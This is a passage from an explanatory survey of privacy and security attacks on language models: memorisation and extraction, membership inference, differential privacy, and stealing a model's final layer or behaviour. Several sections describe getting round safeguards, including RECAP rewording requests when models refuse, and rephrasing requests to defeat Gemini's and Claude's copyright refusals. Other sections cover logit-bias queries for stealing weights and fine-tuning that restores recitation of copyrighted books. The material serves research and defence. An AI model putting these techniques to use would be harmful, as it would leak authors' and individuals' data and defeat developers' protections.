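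A larger model can memorise more because it has more weights in which to fit individual passages as well as general patterns. A longer prompt makes memorised text easier to extract, but doesn't add to what the model has memorised. Thousands of sentences begin with "It was a", whereas the first paragraph of a novel usually has only one continuation. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that a model with six billion weights completed 33% of their test passages exactly when given 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when given 450. They had deliberately included many repeated passages, so these percentages do not apply to training data as a whole.

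### Extraction as a probability

To test for extraction, researchers usually take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In this test the model always picks the most probable next token, so each passage either passes or fails. But chatbots generally sample their text, and users can ask more than once, so a passage that fails the test may still appear on a later attempt.

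Probabilistic extraction therefore measures how likely the exact passage is. Its probability in one sample is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} p_t$$

Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and the geometric mean of their probabilities is 0.87. Then $p = 0.87^{50} \approx 0.00095$, or roughly one in a thousand, and a single attempt will almost certainly fail. The chance that $n$ independent samples all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the passage appears at least once with probability

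$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The chance of producing the passage at least once is about 61% with 1,000 samples and 95% with about 3,200. A researcher can then set a standard, for example that a passage counts as extractable if 10,000 samples have at least a 50% chance of producing it.

The formula also shows how strongly a model must have memorised a text to reproduce long stretches of it. At the same average of 0.87, a 100-token passage has a probability of less than one in a million. A model needs an average of 0.999 to have about a one-in-three chance of reproducing 1,000 tokens without an error.

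Anyone who has the weights can calculate $p$ without sampling. Customers of a commercial model often receive no token probabilities, so they have to estimate $p$ by sampling repeatedly and counting successes.

### The case for a baseline

A high probability does not prove memorisation, because some text is easy to predict. A competent model can finish "The capital of France is" without having memorised any particular page. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argued that researchers should run the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and claim memorisation only for passages that score higher than expected from this comparison text.

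If $N$ unseen passages serve as controls, the test for a candidate passage calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

A small value means that almost no unseen passage scores as well. For example, requiring a value of at most 0.01 keeps the false positive rate at or below 1% if the controls are unseen and otherwise resemble the candidates.

The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the cutoff. With continuations of ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which is the false positive rate. About 24% of the apparent extraction could therefore be text that the model predicted without having memorized it. With 50 tokens, the rates were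 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the second figure turned out to be in the training data.

This weakens studies that count short matches as extraction without testing unseen text, and claims based on prompts that give away the answer. One earlier method searches for an input that makes the model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the input is shorter than the sentence. Its inventors found such an input for a well-known saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then succeeded just as well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

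A passage far above the baseline is still good evidence of memorisation, even though models can complete text outside their training data. The argument therefore also counts against sceptics who dismiss extraction altogether on those grounds. Ahmed and colleagues used only one control novel, but their results hold up well by this standard because they counted only blocks of at least 100 matching words.

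To measure memorisation of whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a later one by the same author. For *The Hunger Games* they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe, which would have been in the model's training data from other sources. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

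The thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$ for a passage of 50 tokens. Ordinary prose by the same author is so unlikely to be generated word for word that even these probabilities indicate memorisation. But nobody could extract such a passage by sampling, because at a probability of $10^{-21}$ and a thousand samples a second, a 95% chance of success would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 samples, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, or 18.7% with small errors allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if its probability exceeds the baseline and a realistic number of queries will produce it.

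### Getting more out of the same model

An attacker can also increase the chance of success by using better prompts or by retraining the model. In *RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025), a second model compares each of the first model's attempts with the real passage and describes what is wrong or missing, without quoting the original. The first model then tries again, up to five times. If it refuses, the system rewords the request.

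They tested this on 35 books and scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts matches in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages over four models:

| Method | Public domain books | Copyrighted books |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the opening and ask for the rest | 0.133 | 0.088 |
| Describe the passage | 0.393 | 0.258 |
| Describe it and get round refusals | 0.509 | 0.366 |
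| RECAP, with corrections as well | 0.621 | 0.460 |

RECAP recovered about 3,000 short passages of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7, while the best earlier method recovered 75. Almost half of the passages did not improve after corrections, and most of the gains came in the first round of correction. Larger models yielded more text, and better-selling books tended to as well.

Duarte and colleagues tested whether the corrections give the text away by including five books published after the models were trained. They recovered at most one passage per book and model, which largely answers that concern. But the system needs a copy of the book to work from, so it can confirm that a model has memorised a known text but is of little use for discovering a secret.

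The study also shows that the amount of text recovered depends heavily on the extraction procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest RECAP scores of the four models, at 0.255 even for public domain books, yet Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a *Harry Potter* novel from it for $2.44.

Fine-tuning can recover even more text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand plot summaries into finished prose. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of the text of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. DeepLearning.AI's *Fine tuning LLMs to expand on summaries unearths pretraining texts* reports that 36 of 51 such books scored above 40% on the study's measure of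 verbatim coverage.

Fine-tuning on artificial text had almost no such effect. This suggests that the books were already in the weights and that fine-tuning on real prose made them accessible. The long verbatim passages are the strongest evidence, since predictability can't plausibly explain 460 consecutive matching words. The result is a problem for developers that sell fine-tuning as a service, because a customer could remove the protection against copying while training the model for an apparently harmless task.

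### Language models that fill in gaps

Most language models write from left to right, but diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Early results suggested that they leak less training data. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model of each kind on the same data, each with 1.1 billion weights, and then fine-tuned both on emails from the energy company Enron. They gave each model the text before an email address and counted the addresses that 10,000 samples would recover with a probability of at least 50%. Of 3,000 addresses, 213 met this threshold with the ordinary model and 16 with the diffusion model. None met it when the diffusion model filled in all the blanks at once, because it could not use its first correct tokens to find the rest.

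Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, objected that this test suits ordinary models, which use only the text before a gap, while a diffusion model can also use the text after it. They considered an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training documents, perhaps because a court ordered their release, and asks the model to fill in the redacted parts.

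They, too, fine-tuned their models on Enron emails. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, recovered 16.3% of email addresses from the preceding text alone and 40.5% from the text on both sides. Without fine-tuning, it recovered only 1.4%, so most of the addresses it recovered were memorized, not guessed. Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text, and about 50% when the attacker sampled 16 candidates and used the following text to choose among them. Diffusion models therefore seem to leak somewhat less under the best attacks tried so far, but the difference is much smaller than in Luo and colleagues' figures. Redaction also protects less than it appears to if someone has trained a model on the unredacted originals.

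### Recovering the data that makes a model useful

Besides outsiders' novels and email addresses, training data contains developers' own secrets, namely the questions and example answers they use to improve a model's reasoning, safety and ability to follow instructions. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open-weight models readily reproduce this material. Chat models use special markers to show where the user's turn begins, and developers usually introduce these only in the later stages of training. When a model receives only the opening marker, it tends to write a question like those used in these stages, and then the answer.

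Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts in this way with OLMo 2 13B and looked for the closest match to each in the published training data. Comparing them letter by letter revealed hardly any memorisation, but the researchers consider this result misleading. In one case, the model had reproduced a maths problem with the same numbers and solution but different wrong answers to choose from, and the pair scored only 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9. The same pair scored 0.99 when the researchers compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They estimate that letter-by-letter comparison misses at least nine tenths of the data that can be extracted.

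That estimate needs a baseline too. Two problems on the same topic will be close in meaning even if a model has memorised neither. Texts that the researchers generated without the user marker still averaged a score of 0.857, against 0.892 with it. The claim would be more convincing if they had also matched the output with comparable questions from outside the training data.

Their practical test does not depend on this point. They fine-tuned a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one fine-tuned on the original data. The model trained on extracted examples scored 78.5% against 73.8% on a test of school mathematics, and 60.5% against 61.2% on a test of general knowledge. It was worse at harder mathematics (17.1% against 20.8%) and much worse at following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). A competitor could therefore recover much of the benefit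 of expensive data without seeing the data itself. The attack does not apply directly to closed models, because their developers insert the markers themselves.

### Deduplication, filters and unlearning

Deduplication removes repeated text, a main cause of memorisation, before training. Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often. Deduplication takes little computation compared with training, so there is little reason not to do it. But software finds exact copies more easily than altered ones, and passages from a popular novel also remain in many quotations, reviews and study guides. Deduplication doesn't help when a developer deliberately trains the model on the same passage several times, as is common in fine-tuning.

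Output filters check a model's answer for protected text before the user sees it. They probably stop much accidental copying, but Ahmed and colleagues' experiments show that they do little against a determined user. Gemini at first returned empty replies with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but changing the request and settings largely overcame this. With Claude, asking for shorter pieces was enough to avoid refusals. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022, using changes of style, that a filter that looks for exact matches misses slightly altered text. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot make anyone use a filter.

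Unlearning is meant to change a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This would be the ideal way to remove a person's details on request, because retraining a large model without them is extremely expensive. However, a model may stop producing a text but still retain it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. This rose to 83% after the researchers applied quantization, a routine way of saving memory by storing the weights with less precision.

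Ordinary further training does not reliably remove memorized data. When Wang and Asokan trained their LLaDA model on general instructions after the Enron emails, it recovered fewer email addresses but about as many phone numbers as before. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that a little fine-tuning brought back books that models had learned not to recite. Anyone who claims to have made a model unlearn something should therefore have to show that the model still cannot reproduce it after fine-tuning and compression, not merely that it no longer answers a direct question.

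For now, the reliable protection is to keep sensitive text out of the training data. If a developer can't do that, differential privacy can limit how much any single record influences the model, with some loss of quality.

### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, distributing the model may infringe copyright even if nobody extracts the work. Two European courts ruled differently on this question within a week of each other.

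In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London rejected the claim that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the model's training during the trial, for lack of evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy. But she held that it must contain a copy of the work, or have contained one at some time, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs. Getty later obtained permission to appeal.

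The Munich Regional Court ruled on *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT wrote out the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics were stored only as numerical weights. The legal exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it allows copies made for analysis but not lasting copies inside a model. The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The ruling was under appeal as of January 2026.

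The judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA proved memorisation of particular songs, while Getty did not argue that the weights held copies of its photographs. An English court might take a different view of one of the 109 pictures that Carlini and colleagues recovered from the family of models in Getty's case. In the two US cases that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, judges found that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works.

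Cooper and colleagues' results pose a harder problem for either court. They show that Llama's weights contain much of *The Da Vinci Code*, but at probabilities so low that no realistic number of samples would produce it. The Munich court considered lyrics that the model produced on request, so its reasoning does not settle whether text that nobody can extract from a model is a copy.

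## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a record was in a model's training data, and it can succeed even when nobody can extract the record itself. Its reliability matters to a patient who wants to hide that her notes were in a psychiatric clinic's file, and to a novelist who wants to prove that a developer used his book. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models to study how reliable membership inference is.

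### The likelihood-ratio test

The simplest test uses a model's loss on a text, which is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss is some evidence that the text was in it. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A nursery rhyme has a low loss under almost any model, and a list of serial numbers has a high one, whether or not they were in the training data.

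Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrected for this with the likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA. To test a record $x$, the attacker does the following:

1. Train many reference models of the same kind as the target model, some with $x$ in their training data and some without it.
2. Compute each reference model's loss on $x$. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw $x$, and another to the losses of those that didn't.
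3. Compute the target model's loss on $x$, written $\ell$, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell)}$$

4. Call $x$ a member if $\Lambda(x)$ is above a threshold. A high threshold produces few false accusations but misses more members.

Suppose a record's loss averages 2.8 on models trained with it and 3.0 on models trained without it, and both sets of losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.8, the likelihood ratio is $e^2$, so that loss is about 7.4 times as likely if the record was in the training data. A nursery rhyme would get a ratio near 1, because its loss is low whether or not the models were trained with it.

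### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely and the second is useless.

They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate, the share of members that a test correctly flags, at a very low false positive rate. Suppose an insurer tests a million people, of whom 1,000 are in a hospital's file. A test that catches half of the patients at a false positive rate of 5% flags 500 patients and about 50,000 other people, so only about 1% of the people it flags are in the file. A test that catches only 5% of the patients, at a false positive rate of 0.001%, flags 50 patients and about ten other people, so most of the people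 it flags are in the file.

The simple loss test fails by this standard. On an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

### Early failures and false successes

LiRA needs many reference models, which takes an enormous amount of computation for large language models, so researchers first tried tests that need less. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five of these tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and a public training set called the Pile. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random member higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and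 1 for a perfect test. Apart from computer code, no type of text gave an AUC above 0.6.

Duan and colleagues say this is partly because developers train language models on an enormous amount of text, most of it used only about once, so a single passage leaves little trace. The line between members and non-members is also blurry for text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared somewhere in it. When the researchers changed a few words of a real member, the tests confidently classified it as a non-member, even though leaking the altered text could do just as much harm.

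Other studies had reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8. Many of them had counted articles published before a model's training cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. But later articles also mention new people, products and events, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting any memorisation. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites work by Meeus and others in which a simple classifier separated such groups almost perfectly, using only the words in each text and not the language model. A test that relies on these differences cannot tell which of two medical notes from the same week was in the training data.

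### What 4,000 models showed

Duan and colleagues' result left open whether the tests were too weak or the task was too hard. Hayes and colleagues addressed this by running LiRA at full strength. They used 128 reference models per attack, since doubling this number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Their models used the GPT-2 architecture and had between 10 million and 1 billion weights. In each experiment, they trained each model on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million web texts, so any given text was in the training data of about half the models.

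LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. On models trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to their size, its AUC stayed below 0.7, ranging from 0.547 for a model with 489 million weights to 0.699 for one with 85 million. The AUC did not rise or fall steadily with model size. More passes over the data made the attack more effective, and a model with 140 million weights reached an AUC of 0.797 after ten passes.

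The AUC is an average, so a few records could be completely exposed without changing it much. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for one model, only 713 were members. Guessing would have found about 500, because half of the pool were members. If only one candidate in a hundred had been a member, about one in 40 texts flagged on equally strong evidence would have been a member. Retraining with the texts in a different order could also reverse many of the verdicts.

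These attackers had advantages that few real ones have, such as knowing the target's design and training procedure and holding a pool that contained all of its training data. Attacking a commercial model in the same way would require dozens of comparable models, which the attacker would have to train, and token probabilities. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) points out that many commercial models do not provide these probabilities. The novelist's best evidence is therefore his own text, extracted from the model, unless that text carried a watermark that leaves traces in a model trained on it. Hayes and colleagues' results do not prove that the largest models are safe from this attack, because their largest model was small by current standards and the attack worked better on larger models when the amount of data stayed the same.

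Fine-tuned models tend to memorise more and are much more vulnerable to membership inference. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data. A recent membership test then reached AUCs above 0.96 on several models. Some of the planted details appeared up to 50 times, which made them easier to detect.

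### Membership tests as a guide to extraction

Extraction attacks have used membership tests since the work on GPT-2. Al Sahili and colleagues measured how much these tests help when the attacker knows the beginning of a passage and wants the rest. They gave a model with 1.3 billion weights the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 training passages and generated 20 continuations per passage. A membership test then chose the continuation most likely to be the original.

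Choosing the continuation the model rated most probable was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best of ten more elaborate tests. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%. The tests were somewhat more useful for deciding afterwards whether to trust the chosen text. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best one identified 40.9% of the correct extractions, compared with 37.2% for plain probability.

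A high membership score also doesn't mean that a record is easy to extract. Among the 713 members that Hayes and colleagues correctly identified, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Noor and colleagues checked whether membership scores predicted which of their planted details the model would reproduce. The test that had scored 0.96 at recognising members scored only 0.544 at this task, close to guessing. A developer who wants to know which records a model will reproduce therefore has to attempt extraction as well.

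### A limit on every possible test

Tests can show that a model leaks, but a failed test doesn't show that it is safe, since a better one may come along. Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead. It requires the training procedure to include enough randomness that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. Let $M(D)$ be the model that procedure $M$ produces from dataset $D$. The procedure is differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $S$ of possible models,

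$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let $D$ contain the patient's record and $D'$ be the same dataset without it. Any attack, however clever, answers "member" for some models and "non-member" for the others. Let $S$ be the set of models for which it answers "member". Then $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$ is the attack's true positive rate and $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$ is its false positive rate. If we ignore $\delta$, this gives

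$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members, even if the attacker has the weights, unlimited computing power and every other record in the dataset. The limit rises quickly with $\varepsilon$, to 0.74% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 14.8% at $\varepsilon = 5$. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the formula gives a figure above 100%, so it no longer limits the attack.

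Researchers can also use the inequality to check a privacy claim. If an attack identifies 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least 100, so the true $\varepsilon$ is at least 4.6.

### The price of private training

The usual defense against these tests is a modified form of training called DP-SGD. At each step, the program works out how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes across a batch and adds random noise, which hides any single example's contribution. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. Larger batches reduce this problem but need more computing power.

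Google used this method throughout the pre-training of VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion weights. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, with batches of about 518,000 sequences. They compared the model with Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of their tests.

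| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| ARC-e (easy school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in a blog post that the model is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between the model and Gemma 3, which also had a newer design and training recipe.

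In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that private training also leads to more false statements. They had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model that is twice as large but was trained on the same data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although OpenAI trained it before the articles in the test existed.

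Fine-tuning showed a similar loss of accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on articles about recent AI products. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 8$ left it at 31.6%. The noise spreads probability over more tokens, including wrong ones, so the model writes something false rather than leaving out what it has not learned. This is a serious drawback in medicine, where both privacy and accuracy matter.

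The loss of quality varies between models. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four small models with $\varepsilon = 5$ and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B, and from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2 1B.

### Facts that many records share

Differential privacy protects individual records, and the developer decides what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the nurse's mobile number appears in only one sequence, the model should behave almost as if it had never seen the number. But if the clinic's website, a staff newsletter and several archived copies all contain the number, the model may learn it. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge this, and say it would be better to protect all of a user's data as one unit where developers can tell which data belongs to which user.

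The guarantee weakens rapidly when a sequence is repeated, because each copy counts as a separate record. Removing one copy can change a probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so removing $k$ copies can change it by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, again ignoring $\delta$. Google's training mixture included some documents up to seven times. For seven copies, $\varepsilon = 2$ becomes 14, and the factor is about 1.2 million.

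Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma. VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee is weakest for repeated text, so Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. Some of these passages may be predictable, and they could not check whether the passages were in VaultGemma's training data. But in one case the model correctly completed a cryptographic hash, which it could not plausibly have guessed. Private training seems to have reduced the memorisation of repeated text without preventing it.

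In practice, private training can protect repeated data better than its formal guarantee implies. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the guarantee is meaningless for a phone number that appears 50 times. Yet Noor and colleagues extracted none of their planted details from any of the four privately fine-tuned models. With ordinary fine-tuning, they extracted 94.7% of the details that appeared 20 times in Llama's fine-tuning data. They tried only a few samples per detail, so a more persistent attacker might extract more.

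The guarantee also covers only the training stage in which the developer used it. Google's documentation page for the model, *vaultgemma 1b*, recommends it as a base for fine-tuning on sensitive data such as health records. But when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without this guarantee, they could extract 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times. Private fine-tuning stopped the extraction, but accuracy on the sentence test fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, no better than guessing among its three answers.

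## Copying a model through its public interface

Attackers can use a model's answers to extract its training data or to steal the model itself by copying its weights or behaviour. They have so far copied only a small part of the weights of any large commercial model through a public interface. Copying behaviour has become common enough that US security agencies have issued a warning about it.

### Recovering the final layer

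Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. Their method depends on how a language model computes logits. The model first reduces the context to a hidden vector $v$, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's hidden size. The final layer then multiplies $v$ by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

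$$z = Wv$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size. The first LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192. They compute 32,000 logits from a few thousand numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a hidden size of two. The table shows its matrix and the logits for three prompts.

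| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt A, $v = (2, 1)$ | Prompt B, $v = (1, 3)$ | Prompt C, $v = (3, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| ball | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| car | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| tree | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

An attacker sees the three lists of logits but neither $W$ nor the hidden vectors. In every row, C equals twice A minus B. The logits for any other prompt will also be a combination of A and B, so the attacker needs only the values for "cat" and "dog" to calculate the other three. Each list is a point in five-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one two-dimensional plane, so the attacker can infer that the hidden size is two.

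The same lists also reveal the matrix, though not exactly. Written side by side, columns A and B equal $WG$, where $G$ is a two-by-two matrix made from the two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know $G$, and no number of further logits will reveal it, because a model with the matrix $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}v$ would produce identical logits:

$$(WG)(G^{-1}v) = Wv$$

For a real model, the attacker collects lists until new ones stop adding dimensions. Computers round their numbers, so no list is a perfect mixture of the others. To deal with this, Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where the variation drops to the level of rounding errors. For Pythia 1.4B, the drop came almost exactly at the true hidden size of 2,048. The method was off by at most one for five of the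 six open models tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where it gave 757 instead of 768, but that model uses only 757 dimensions in practice.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

No commercial interface that the researchers knew of returned full lists of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, for the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. By adding a large bias $B$ to four tokens, an attacker could lift them into the top five beside the model's own first choice, $R$. Softmax shifts all five log-probabilities $y$ by the same amount, so the shift cancels when the attacker subtracts one from another:

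$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query revealed four logits relative to $R$, so the attacker could cover the whole vocabulary by repeating such queries. OpenAI permitted the experiment and confirmed the sizes were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
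| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the matrix only for ada and babbage, and then deleted the data. They did not recover the other three matrices, in order to protect the weights. OpenAI asked them not to publish the size of the GPT-3.5 models.

The final layer contains only a small share of a model's weights. In the largest LLaMA, it is a 32,000 by 8,192 matrix, about 0.4% of the model's 65 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because the operations between them are not simple matrix multiplications, and they expect no immediate practical harm from stealing the final layer. However, the hidden size could help a competitor estimate the model's total size, which OpenAI had refused to publish for GPT-4.

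Methods for recovering every layer exist, but for much simpler networks. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why these methods fail on large language models. For example, the models accept only whole tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change an input very slightly and watch the effect. Shipman (2025), in *AI Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, quotes a researcher who warns that such attacks are already happening and that ChatGPT, too, is a neural network, which makes the danger to chatbots sound closer than it is. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies in theory when an efficient algorithm can copy simpler models of text, such as the hidden Markov models used in early language processing.

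OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to stop the attack or make it more expensive. The paper sets out what such changes cost customers:

- Removing the logit bias would stop every version of the attack in the paper, but some developers use it to restrict a model to a set of permitted answers. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve part of that use.
- Banning requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can also find the logits by adjusting the biases until a different token wins.
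- Adding noise to the logits makes them less useful to everyone.
- Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt requires the provider to track queries across all its customers, since an attacker can open several accounts. The pooled records would be a privacy risk in themselves.

A provider can also disguise the hidden size by adding dummy dimensions to the final layer. The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. This hardly affects the model's answers, but it protects only the size.

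### Copying behaviour

A competitor rarely needs a model's original weights to copy it, because it can distil the stronger "teacher" model by fine-tuning its own "student" model on the teacher's answers to many prompts. It can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts or generate practice tasks. The student has its own weights and may have a completely different design.

Stolen weights would answer every prompt as the original model does, including with the same refusals. A student model only approximates its teacher, and mostly on the kinds of task in the transcripts it was trained on. Whoever trains the student chooses those transcripts and has no reason to include refusals, which supports the argument from Anthropic and OpenAI that a student can acquire dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards.

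Besides distilling their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, some developers train on other companies' models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines generated some early training data for its Inkling model with other models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, considers distillation illicit when a covert, industrial-scale campaign copies a model's abilities without authorisation. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is clearly fraud, but whether a paying customer may train on a model's answers depends on the contract. Fortune (2026) described a debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

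### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

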